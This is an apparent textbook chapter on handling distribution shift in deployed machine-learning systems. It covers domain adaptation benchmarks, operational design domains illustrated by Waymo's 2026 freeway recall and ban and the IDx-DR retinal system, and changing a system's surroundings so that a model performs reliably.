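A model that is accurate at the old site can be inaccurate at the new one, even if the features are identical at both. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show this in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* with an example in which each case is a single number x.

| | Old site | New site |
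|---|---|---|
| Range of x | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| The answer is yes when | x is above −0.5 | x is below 1.5 |
| Alignment | Add 1 | Subtract 1 |
| Range after alignment | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| The answer is yes when the aligned number is | above 0.5 | below 0.5 |

Before alignment, a model that answers yes between −0.5 and 1.5 is right in every case at both sites. After alignment, the sites look identical, but every correct answer at one is wrong at the other. For example, an old case at −0.2 and a new case at 1.8 both become 0.8, although the old one is a yes and the new one a no. The two error rates therefore always add up to 100%, so a model that is perfect at the old site is wrong in every case at the new one. The bound still holds, because alignment has raised λ from 0 to 1.

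The developer could have aligned the sites correctly by replacing each new x with 2 − x. The new cases would also have spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the answer would have been yes above 0.5 at both sites. The unlabelled data fit both alignments equally well, so the developer needs labels, or knowledge of how the sites differ, to tell which one is right.

Alignment also conflicts with label shift. If the features have the same distribution at both sites, the model must raise alarms for the same share of patients at each. When 20% of patients are sick at the hospital and 2% at the clinic, its error rates at the two sites must add up to at least 18 percentage points. Zhao's team proves a more general lower bound, ½D², where D measures the distance between the proportions of answers at the two sites. In this example the bound is only about 3.4 points, and the team notes that it is not always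 the tightest possible.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digit images with different proportions of each digit. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the new collection rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the old collection kept rising. An operator without labels from the new site could not measure this decline, and so would not know when to stop training.

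### Self-training and self-supervised pretraining

In *self-training*, the developer runs the model on unlabelled images from the new site and trains it on its own predictions as if they were correct. The basic method, Pseudo-Label, updates these predictions continually. FixMatch trains the model to make the same prediction for a heavily altered copy of an image as it made for a lightly altered copy. Noisy Student works in slower rounds, training one model to completion on the real labels, using it to label the new images, and then training another model on both sets of labelled images.

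Self-training can work when the model's mistakes are scattered, because the correct answers for similar images outweigh them. A shortcut produces the same mistake repeatedly, and training on those wrong answers strengthens the shortcut.

In *self-supervised pretraining*, the developer first trains the network on a task that needs no labels, then fine-tunes it on the labelled old data. This avoids using the model's answers. SwAV, for example, learns to assign images to clusters, and masked language modelling trains a network to fill in missing words.

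### What unlabelled data added in practice

In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2022) compared these methods on realistic shifts. Their WILDS 2.0 benchmark adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. They used unlabelled data from the target environments for six tasks, and from other environments for the other two, animal species and online comments. The table gives their scores on the unfamiliar test data, with the same measures as in the original benchmark. Plain training means minimising the average loss on the labelled data and ignoring the unlabelled data.

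| Task | Plain training | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Tumour | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Land use | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Wealth | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Wheat heads | 50.5 | – | – | 42.7 | – | 49.3 | – |
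| Molecules | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – |
| Online comments | 66.6 | – | – | 66.9 | – | – | 65.7 |
| Product reviews | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | – | 53.9 |

Plain training scored higher in 30 of the 35 comparisons, although many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The only clear gains came from Noisy Student and SwAV on the tumour and land-use tasks. On the tumour task, SwAV reached 91.4% at the fifth hospital, slightly above plain training's score at the training hospitals, so it removed practically all of the loss.

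Part of the high baseline on that task comes from *data augmentation*, training on randomly altered copies of the images. Some alterations changed the colours to imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue. Augmentation alone raised the accuracy of plain training from 70.8% to 82.0%, without any data from the new hospital.

DANN's low score on the tumour task may be an example of the conflict with label shift. Half of the labelled patches contained tumour, but the team estimates that only about 5% of the unlabelled ones did. Matching the features across such different mixtures would tend to make tumour and healthy tissue look alike to the model.

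For four tasks, the team also trained models on the "unlabelled" examples with their true labels. On land use, this raised worst-region accuracy from 34.8% to 58.7%, compared with a three-point gain from Noisy Student, which used the same images without labels. On animal species, the labels raised macro F1 by about 12 points, while none of the methods without labels improved it. On comments and reviews, even the labels added only two or three points, so a shortage of data was probably not the main problem.

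All the methods except CORAL beat plain training when Sagawa and colleagues tested them on a standard shift from photographs to sketches, so faulty software does not explain their poor results elsewhere. But the team chose each method's settings using labelled data from an additional unfamiliar environment. An operator without such labels would have to guess the settings and could expect somewhat worse results.

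### Adapting to the live stream

Sometimes the operator cannot store images or retrain the model, and has only the inputs that arrive during use. *Test-time adaptation* adjusts the model as they arrive. One common method changes the network's normalisation layers, which subtract a feature's average and divide by its standard deviation. These layers normally use the average and standard deviation from the training data, and the method replaces them with values from recent inputs.

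Suppose a brightness feature had an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 in training. A darker camera at the new site produces an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. A lamp that reads 80 on this camera is two standard deviations above the local average, but a network using the training statistics would treat it as one standard deviation below average. Replacing those statistics with the new site's average and standard deviation corrects this without any labels.

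The correction assumes that the recent inputs contain the usual mix of cases. If a camera records only lamps for an hour, the local average becomes the brightness of a lamp, and the network no longer treats lamps as bright. Some methods also change the network's weights to make its answers more confident, which can reinforce mistakes in the same way as self-training.

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) compared 19 approaches, including a normalisation method called BN-Adapt. They concluded that adaptive methods brought limited improvement, if any. Continual adaptation also poses a practical problem in medicine and other regulated work, because a model that keeps changing is no longer the one that passed external validation. An operator therefore needs a fixed copy to run beside it and a way to switch back.

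### Invariant risk minimisation

With no data from the new site, the developer can only look for patterns that hold across the training sites. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) learns features for which the same final layer works best at every training site. It therefore discards a cue whose reliability varies between sites, even one that is useful at all of them.

The standard test is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two classes, coloured red or green. The digit's shape matches the label in 75% of cases in every environment, because the designers added errors to the labels. Colour matches the label in 90% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. An ordinarily trained model relies mostly on colour. IRM should ignore colour because its reliability differs between the two training environments, whereas shape is equally reliable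 in both.

In practice, whether invariant risk minimization (IRM) beats plain training depends on how the developer chooses the settings. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports 21.1% accuracy for plain training in the reversed environment and 21.5% for IRM, when guessing would give 50%. The paper's own method reached 59.9%. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested on each environment in turn and averaged the results. Plain training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8% when the settings were chosen on held-out data from the training environments. When they were chosen on data from the test environment, the scores were 58.5% and 70.2%.

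As in the earlier cue example, models that rely on the cue score better on held-out data from the training environments, so the version with the best score is the one in which IRM has had the least effect. A developer in this position has no data from the test environment to use instead.

IRM also cannot remove a cue that is equally reliable at every training site, because the cue looks as stable as a real sign.

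### How often plain training held its own

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test for such methods, because researchers had been comparing results from different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. They trained 45,900 networks to compare plain training with eight alternatives on seven image datasets. Besides IRM, DANN and CORAL, the alternatives included group distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which gives more weight to the environments with the largest errors, and Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different environments. The table gives the average accuracy in unfamiliar environments.

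| Data used to choose the settings | Plain training | Best alternative | Worst alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 65.5% (DRO) |
| Each training environment, left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 61.1% (class-conditional DANN) |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 68.2% (DANN) |

MMD is another method of aligning features. The alternatives had a higher average than plain training in 10 of the 24 comparisons, always by less than one point. The second row looks worse mainly because of Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, plain training scores about 69.5% in the first row and 68.7% in the second, so these results are weak evidence against leaving out whole sites.

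Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strength of plain training to a larger pretrained network, data augmentation and careful tuning, and accept that some alternatives might outperform it with similar care. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) later reported similar results on five of the datasets, with 63.3% for plain training, 61.6% for IRM and 63.6% for the best of the other standard methods listed. Each of those datasets has only four or six environments, which gives a method little chance to learn what stays constant across them.

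Wiles's team reached a more optimistic conclusion after training more than 85,000 models on six datasets. The team tested how models handled a misleading cue in the training data, conditions with few training examples, and conditions with none. Some methods clearly beat the team's baseline, but the largest gains came from pretraining and augmentation, and DomainBed's plain training already included both on most datasets. The specialised domain-generalisation methods were rarely much better than ordinary augmentation, so the two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest.

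Wiles and colleagues found that no method was best everywhere. When the training data contained a misleading cue, the best results came from a network that learned to redraw images with the misleading attribute changed, for example in another colour. Pretraining did best when some conditions had few examples. Augmentation or DANN did best on tumour images from new hospitals. DANN was one of the worst methods on that task in WILDS 2.0, but WILDS 2.0 used it differently, to match labelled images to unlabelled ones from the target hospital. Wiles and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot tell from the dataset alone which method will work. They recommend first trying augmentations that imitate the expected change, and using a pretrained network.

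### Larger pretrained models

These comparisons date from 2020 to 2022 and used networks that are small by current standards. Many of the WILDS 2.0 models started from networks pretrained on ImageNet or from models related to BERT, and still lost accuracy in new environments. Larger models such as CLIP learn from far more varied images, which could reduce the benefit of adaptation or make a few local labels more useful, but the older results are not enough to tell which.

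Published scores are also a poor guide for choosing a method. In their 2025 survey, Tamang and colleagues compare the highest scores reported by each method's inventors, without rerunning the methods. Differences in networks and tuning can then look like differences between methods, which is the problem DomainBed was meant to solve.

An operator can run a small local trial to test whether adapting the model helps. The operator labels 200 cases, keeps them out of training, and runs both the unchanged model and the adapted one on them. Only the cases on which the two models disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 40 cases, and the adapted model is right on 28 of those and the unchanged model on the other 12, the adapted model's accuracy is 8 percentage points higher, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. Confirming a one-point advantage at the same rate of disagreement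 would take about 7,700 labelled cases. An operator with that many labels would probably gain more by fine-tuning on them.

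## Restricting the conditions of use

If a model still performs badly in some conditions after adaptation, the operator can restrict its use to other conditions. The stated conditions for its use are called its operational design domain (ODD), a term from self-driving vehicles. The standard definition, quoted in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), includes limits on place, time of day and environment, and on the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Medical and industrial systems have similar limits under other names.

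### What a restriction gains

Suppose an operator's system classifies 100,000 images a month, some taken in good conditions and some in poor ones.

| Conditions | Images a month | Error rate | Errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80,000 | 1% | 800 |
| Poor | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 2.8% | 2,800 |

If the operator uses the system only in good conditions, its error rate falls from 2.8% to 1%. Its *coverage*, the share of cases it handles itself, falls from 100% to 80%.

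The other 20,000 images still have to be handled. The *fallback* is what happens to a case the system does not handle, and here it might be a person who looks at the image. The restriction reduces total errors only if the fallback makes fewer errors than the model would in the conditions the operator has excluded. If people get 3% of the poor images wrong, they make 600 errors, and the total drops from 2,800 to 1,400. If the poor images are so dark that people get 12% wrong, the total rises to 3,200.

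When the mix of conditions shifts, a restricted system's coverage changes rather than its error rate. If poor conditions make up 40% of images in winter, the unrestricted system's error rate rises to 4.6%. The restricted system's error rate stays at 1%, but its coverage drops to 60%, so the operator needs twice as many people to check images.

### Writing the limits

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle between a factory's buildings. Its engineers might write the following limits (the numbers are invented).

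| Condition | Limit | How staff observe it | Test data | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Four mapped routes | Position on the site map | Runs on all four routes | Stop and call a driver |
| Light | At least 500 lux | Light meter on the shuttle | Labelled images from 500 lux upwards, many of them close to 500 | Drive slowly to the next stop and park |
| Rain | At most 4 mm an hour | Rain gauge on a roof | Runs in rain of up to 4 mm an hour | Drive slowly to the next stop and park |
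| Ice | Road surface above 3°C | Thermometer in the road | Braking tests on dry and wet surfaces | Stay in the depot |
| Camera | One named model, cleaned that day | Maintenance log | Images from that model | Stay in the depot |

The first task is to list the conditions that could affect safety. Engineers can check their list against published ones, but Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, warns that none of these is presented as complete. He gives the example of a vehicle's camera that works badly when bright sunlight strikes it at an angle. A limit of "daylight, no rain" would let the vehicle drive in those conditions. One of the lists he cites includes rare situations that the vehicle must still handle, such as toll booths and police traffic stops.

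Staff or a sensor must be able to observe whether each limit is met. For example, a meter can show whether the light is above 500 lux, whereas two people may disagree about whether visibility is "good". The engineers also have to decide how much detail to include, because a very detailed description of the conditions becomes too large to work with. Hawkins suggests starting with broad conditions and adding detail only where it turns out to affect the vehicle.

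Next, the engineers need test data for each limit. If a model makes no errors in 299 independent test cases, its true error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a model with a 1% error rate would pass all 299 only 5% of the time. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass this test only about 22% of the time, so most developers would need a larger test that allows a few errors. Testing each combination of conditions separately requires many more cases. Four routes, four levels of light and three levels of rain make 48 combinations, which would require 14,352 cases at 299 each.

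A company that cannot do this can concentrate its tests near the limits, for example by combining the darkest and wettest conditions it allows. If the model handles those well, it will probably handle brighter and drier conditions too, although more light is not always easier, as with low sun. The company would learn little about performance near the limits by testing only on typical days.

Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* proposes a procedure for connecting the written limits to the training data as well. Engineers describe the domain in plain language, break it into dimensions such as road type and weather, and list the scenarios these allow. They then check how many examples the dataset has for each scenario, remove the examples outside the domain and collect the missing ones. The work is a doctoral project, and Rabe has not yet measured how the procedure affects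 a model's accuracy. Finding the gaps is clearly useful, but removing examples is riskier because images from outside the domain may stop the model from relying on a shortcut.

Hawkins says that developers must show that the vehicle is safe within its stated conditions, that it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and that it can then reach a safe state. The fallback also needs its own limits, because it can be acceptable in one domain and dangerous in another. For example, stopping is probably safe for a shuttle on a quiet factory road, but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

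### When the limits miss what the model finds hard

Operators usually describe conditions in terms of roads, weather or types of patient. A model receives pixels or numbers, and those descriptions may not capture what makes a case hard for it. In the WILDS tumour task, for example, "lymph-node tissue from a Dutch hospital" described every slide, but the model was far less accurate on slides from the fifth hospital.

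Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, therefore define domains for aviation by the data a model receives. They list three groups of parameters:

- conditions outside the aircraft, such as temperature and wind, or the brightness, contrast and blur of a camera image
- the aircraft's own state, such as its altitude, speed and angle
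- the health of the system, including whether it has to keep working after a sensor fails

They also define separate domains for the model and the system that contains it. In their example, a component that helps with take-off must work at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little data on take-offs below sea level to train a model for them, so they restrict the model to sea level and above. The rest of the component has to recognise lower altitudes and use another method there, so the aircraft can still operate across the full range.

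Even so, the limits can be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the stated domain is too small if the aircraft maker wants the component to serve them. A domain can also be too broad, which is harder to notice. Suppose the model receives a speed of Mach 0.3 at an altitude of 14,000 feet. Both values are within the limits, but the model gives a response suited to Mach 0.225. The developers left air temperature out of the domain, although it affects the speed of sound and therefore the Mach number. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" data for inputs that satisfy every stated limit but would fall outside the domain if it included one more parameter.

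A monitor that checks the stated limits cannot detect cases where the domain is missing a parameter. Kaakai and colleagues note that if the system could detect them, the parameter would already be in the domain. Sometimes an impossible output from the model reveals the problem. Otherwise developers have to find the missing parameter through testing or experience in service, and then revise the domain to include it.

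Data errors can also make a case outside the limits appear to be within them. If a conversion mistake turns 20,000 feet into 2,000, the model treats an altitude it should never receive as an ordinary one. A second, independent altitude reading would reveal the mistake.

A poorly chosen limit can lose much of the benefit of a restriction. Suppose the operator in the running example bans night images, which make up 20% of the total, as a proxy for poor ones. Half the night images are well lit, and half the poor images come from daytime glare. The system still handles 80,000 images, but 10,000 of them are poor, so it makes 700 + 1,000 = 1,700 errors. Its error rate is 2.1%, compared with 1% if the operator had banned the poor images themselves, for the same loss of coverage. To avoid this, the operator can look for what the model's errors in testing have in common, such as low contrast, and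 base the limit on that.

### What an operator must know first

In *AI and the path to envelopment* (2019), the philosopher Scott Robbins lists five things that people must know about a machine before they can decide where it may be used. He borrows the idea of enveloping from Luciano Floridi, who uses the term to mean shaping a machine's surroundings so that it can succeed in them despite its limitations.

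| What to know | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | It shows which cases the model has learned from | Skin-cancer models trained mostly on fair skin do poorly on darker skin |
| Inputs | Several kinds of data may combine to produce one decision | A mole classifier receives one picture, while a driverless car combines many sensors |
| Function | Nobody can measure success at an undefined task | An algorithm listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest |
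| Outputs | They determine how much harm the machine can do | A program that plays Go can only make legal moves |
| Boundaries | They limit the situations the machine will meet | A robot vacuum cleaner stays on one floor, which its owner can inspect |

The five matter together. A Go program could safely receive any input, because its only output is a move in a game. A driverless car can encounter an unlimited range of situations and can kill someone, so it needs much stricter boundaries. For the emergency-call algorithm, Robbins argues that a missed cardiac arrest leaves the caller no worse off than they would have been without the algorithm. This holds only if the person taking the call does not treat the lack of an alert as evidence against cardiac arrest.

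Robbins wants to show that people can safely use a model without knowing how it reaches its answers, as long as they know these five things. The pneumonia models are a difficult case for this view. A hospital could have known that Zech and colleagues' pooled model was trained on X-rays from two named sites, received an X-ray and returned a probability of pneumonia, but these facts would not have shown how well the model could exploit differences between the two hospitals. Robbins accepts that a machine with clear boundaries may still perform badly and that its users have to measure this. But they must include sites where a shortcut would fail, so the list is a starting point for writing limits and cannot replace external validation.

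### Waymo's permit in California

Robbins considered driverless cars too hard to confine and concluded that putting them on the road would be unethical. By January 2026, Waymo was providing more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week, according to its *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The filing sets out the operational design domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved in November 2025.

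The domain includes freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and at any time of day or night. It also includes all rain and fog, although Waymo had to recall vehicles in May 2026 over flooded roads. The only weather it excludes is "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway", and the only other firm limit is a map of the areas where the cars may operate.

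These limits are harder to check than the shuttle's because the statement does not define "widespread" or specify a sensor or weather report that would settle the question. Its fallback is that a car that meets conditions outside its limits should be able to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which usually means stopping somewhere reasonably safe.

Waymo can also set tighter limits for some or all of its cars, by time of day, weather or road feature, and change them at any time. This lets the company react to a problem within hours. Because the approved domain is only an outer boundary, the public cannot tell from it which limits apply on a given day. Waymo says that its technology transfers well to new places, but that the company validates the system in each new area before operating there without a driver.

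### The freeway recall of 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The approved domain included freeways and did not exclude road works, so the cars were supposed to handle construction zones.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes six incidents in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo's safety committee met the next day, and the company restricted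 freeway driving again.

On 8 June, Waymo's safety board decided to recall the software on 3,871 vehicles. In its letter of 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the regulator NHTSA describes the freeway restriction as the interim measure while Waymo developed a remedy. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, and every vehicle capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

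Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Public rides returned on 29 July, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). The company said the service would include areas with construction, according to Gizmodo.

Waymo's restriction had to be much wider than the problem. Part of the fault was that the cars failed to recognise construction zones, so the company could not simply bar them from those zones. It could bar them from freeways, because a map shows where freeways are. A list of planned road works allows a narrower restriction, but it will miss a closure that a crew sets up without notice.

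The remedy did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV banned the company's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

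Operators need as much evidence to lift a restriction as to set one. The recall report describes the software changes but gives no test results, so readers cannot judge from it whether the cars were ready to return to freeways in June. Even a test in which cars passed 299 construction zones without entering one would show only, with 95% confidence, that a car enters fewer than 1% of them. At a rate just below 1%, a fleet that passed 1,000 zones a week would still enter almost ten of them a week.

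Restrictions on freeways also make the service worse. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that the pause could change the routes, length and cost of trips in California. An operator therefore has a commercial reason to lift a restriction early, which is a reason to agree beforehand on the test results required to lift it.

### A retinal system tied to one camera

Medical regulators often approve a system only for a narrow use. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) without a doctor interpreting the images. The authorisation covered adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and it specified the camera, the Topcon NW400. If the images are good enough, the system recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist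 or testing again in 12 months. Otherwise it gives no result, and staff have to take new images or refer the patient.

Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The people who took the pictures had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training, so the trial also tested the system with the kind of staff who would use it. Specialists at a separate reading centre determined the correct answers from more detailed images.

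| | Patients | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 198 | 173 (87%) |
| No more than mild retinopathy | 621 | 556 (90%) |

In the trial, the system gave a result for these 819 patients, 96% of the 852 for whom the reading centre had a usable answer. It could not give a result for the other 33, so a clinic that adopts the system needs a way to refer such patients.

Naming the camera ties the permitted use to the test data. D'Amour and colleagues' results with another retinal model suggest that a clinic buying a different camera cannot assume the trial results still apply, even if the new camera takes sharper pictures.

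Even with the named camera, the share of patients who have the disease can differ from the trial. In the trial, about 24% of the patients with a result had more than mild retinopathy, and 73% of the system's referrals were correct. At a clinic where 10% of patients have more than mild retinopathy, only about half the referrals would be correct, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The clinic would have to plan for the higher share of incorrect referrals when arranging specialist appointments.

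### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also connects permitted use to data. It defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider has in mind, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices, the training, validation and test data will have to be relevant and sufficiently representative for that purpose.

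Article 10 adds that the data must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends the system to be used, as far as the purpose requires. Suppose a company trains a retinal system on images from a university hospital and sells it to rural clinics, where nurses use hand-held cameras. The company would have to show that its data reflect those clinics, the cameras and the way nurses use them. It could collect images there or state a narrower purpose that its existing data support.

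The Act also places duties on the organisations that use these systems. They will have to follow the instructions and, if they control the input data, make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A clinic that switches to an unsupported camera could therefore breach its own duties, even if the provider has met all its obligations.

However, the provider writes the intended purpose, and the Act does not specify how many sites or images make a dataset sufficiently representative. A broad purpose such as "for use in primary care" leaves room for argument about which clinics the data must cover. Specifying the camera, the age range and the excluded patients leaves much less room, and also gives clinic staff limits they can check.

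## Changing the surroundings to suit the model

Limiting a system to certain conditions leaves its surroundings unchanged, and someone else has to handle the excluded cases. An operator can instead change the surroundings so that fewer difficult cases arise.

In the previous section's example, 20,000 of the operator's 100,000 images a month were taken in poor conditions, where the error rate was 10% instead of 1%. If the only problem with those images is darkness, the operator can install lamps. The table shows the results if the lamps turn 15,000 of the poor images into good ones and people again get 3% of poor images wrong.

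| Response | Errors by the model | Errors by people | Total errors | Images people check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,800 | 0 | 2,800 | 0 |
| Restriction to good conditions | 800 | 600 | 1,400 | 20,000 |
| Lamps | 1,450 | 0 | 1,450 | 0 |
| Lamps and restriction | 950 | 150 | 1,100 | 5,000 |

The lamps reduce errors almost as much as the restriction does, and nobody has to check images by hand. They bring P(x) at the site closer to that of the training data. They do not help with concept shift, such as a change in a factory's tolerance for scratches.

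### Enveloping

Floridi calls such alterations "enveloping", a term from robotics, where an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Floridi (2011) notes in *Children of the Fourth Revolution* that some machines, such as dishwashers, come with their envelope. In other cases, a company tailors a whole industrial building to its robots.

A person washing dishes by hand has to find each plate, judge how dirty it is and hold it without dropping it. A dishwasher does none of this, because racks hold the plates apart, a watertight door lets the machine spray everything at once, and every plate gets the same wash. Its designers built a box in which the hard parts of the task, seeing and gripping, are unnecessary. Similarly, a clamp in a factory holds each part in the same place so that a robot arm can repeat one movement all day. A person may still have to load either machine.

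Floridi also argued that drones and driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because their surroundings had become more suitable, not because machines had become intelligent. That argument fits the dishwasher better than the driverless taxis of 2026. Waymo's approved domain in California covers ordinary streets and rural roads, which were designed for human drivers. Its cars still benefit from some preparation of their surroundings, such as lists of planned road closures, but much of the improvement must have come from the cars themselves.

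### Why regular surroundings let a simple agent succeed

*Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) explains why a simple program can do well in orderly surroundings. Its example is Toast, a program that plays a short-order cook in a simulated kitchen. Toast can prepare several dishes at once without making a plan or remembering what it has done.

Toast picks an ingredient that is already cooking and looks up the next step for it. An egg, for instance, goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked, and only one action is possible at each stage. If the step needs a tool and every tool of that kind is dirty, Toast cleans one. Otherwise it carries out the step, then picks an ingredient again.

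This works because of regularities in the kitchen. Tools are easy to reset, and one clean fork is as good as another. In one version of the program, eggs in use stay in the workspace and spare eggs stay in the refrigerator, so any egg the cook sees needs attention. Ten eggs with four possible states each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, but the cook only has to recognise which of the four states the egg in front of it is in.

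Agre and Horswill express the simplification as a condition:

π(a′(s′)) = a(π(s′))

Here s′ is the state of the whole kitchen, and π reduces it to the state of one egg. The action a′ is breaking that egg in the real kitchen, and a is breaking it in an imaginary kitchen that contains nothing else. The condition holds if acting and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then acting. If it holds for every action, a procedure that cooks the egg in the imaginary kitchen also cooks it in the real one.

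The procedure depends on everyone keeping to the arrangement. If somebody leaves a spare egg in the workspace, Toast will cook it. Agre and Horswill acknowledge that people do not always use things in the customary way and may open a lid with a spoon handle when nothing better is available. Toast ran only in simulation, so it illustrates the principle but does not show how often such arrangements last in a working kitchen.

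### What four settings hold fixed

The same reasoning applies to systems that use cameras. For each one, the operator can ask which differences between images are irrelevant to the answer, and which of those someone could remove before the images are taken.

| Setting | What people fix | Variation this removes | What still varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory inspection | The lamp, the camera and the position of the part | Brightness, shadows, apparent size and angle | The material and the kinds of defect |
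| Robot warehouse | Coded markers on the floor, and fences | Uncertainty about position, and people in the way | Dropped goods and damaged markers |
| Passport photograph and border gate | Pose, expression, background and light | Differences between two pictures of the same face | Ageing, hair and injuries |
| Crop robot | A shroud with lamps inside, and the camera's height | Sun, cloud and moving shadows | Soil, growth stage and species of weed |

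**Factory inspection.** The brightness a camera records is roughly the light falling on a surface multiplied by the share the surface reflects. Suppose undamaged metal reflects 60% of the light towards the camera and a scratch reflects 45%. In a hall with windows, the light might vary between 100 and 160 units during the day. Undamaged metal would then read between 60 and 96, and a scratch between 45 and 72, so a reading of 65 could come from either.

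A hood that keeps out daylight, with a steady lamp inside, might hold the light between 98 and 102 units. Sound metal then reads about 59 to 61 and a scratch about 44 to 46, so a threshold of 52 separates them every time. Placing the lamp at a low angle can also add contrast. Most of the light bounces off smooth metal away from the camera, but the edges of a scratch scatter some of it up towards the camera, so the scratch appears as a bright line on a dark surface.

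Keeping the camera and the part in fixed positions removes differences in apparent size and angle between images. A scratch that is 20 pixels long from 30 centimetres away is 10 pixels long from 60. If the camera sits on a rigid bracket and the conveyor stops each part in the same position, each pixel shows the same spot on every part, and the software can compare it with the same pixel in a picture of a good part.

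This also reduces testing. Four levels of light, three distances and five angles make 60 combinations, which would take 17,940 test cases at the previous section's rate of 299 per combination. With all three fixed, 299 would be enough to support the same claim.

**Robot warehouses.** A wheeled robot can estimate its position by counting the turns of its wheels, but the error grows as the wheels slip. If the error is 1% of the distance travelled, the robot may be a metre out after 100 metres. Warehouse operators correct this by putting coded squares on the floor. A camera under the robot reads each code, and the robot looks up its exact position, which cancels the accumulated error. With a square every metre, the robot is never more than about a centimetre out.

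Closing the floor to people removes a harder problem, because the robots no longer have to recognise a person crouching behind a shelf or predict which way that person will walk. Everything that moves is then another robot, and the central software already has each robot's position and planned route. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* lists the absence of people as one possible operating condition for mobile robots, and gives robots in safety cages as an example of high automation in a very restricted environment. The condition restricts how the robots may be used, and operators alter the site to meet it by putting up a fence. When someone has to go in to pick up a fallen box, the robots nearby must stop, because the condition no longer holds.

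*Towards Robotic Things in Society* (Loke, 2019) extends the idea to public spaces, suggesting beacons in shopping malls so that robots and drones can locate themselves precisely. The beacons would serve the same purpose as the floor markers, but a mall cannot fence customers out of the robots' work area, so the robots would still need to detect people.

An automatic border gate compares a live picture of the traveller with the photograph stored in their passport. The software turns each picture into a list of numbers and calculates how similar the two lists are. Two pictures of the same person can differ because the head has turned, the light comes from another side or the person is smiling. Passport photograph rules therefore require applicants to face the camera with a neutral expression, in even light and against a plain background. The gate recreates these conditions by showing travellers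 where to stand and look, and lighting their faces evenly.

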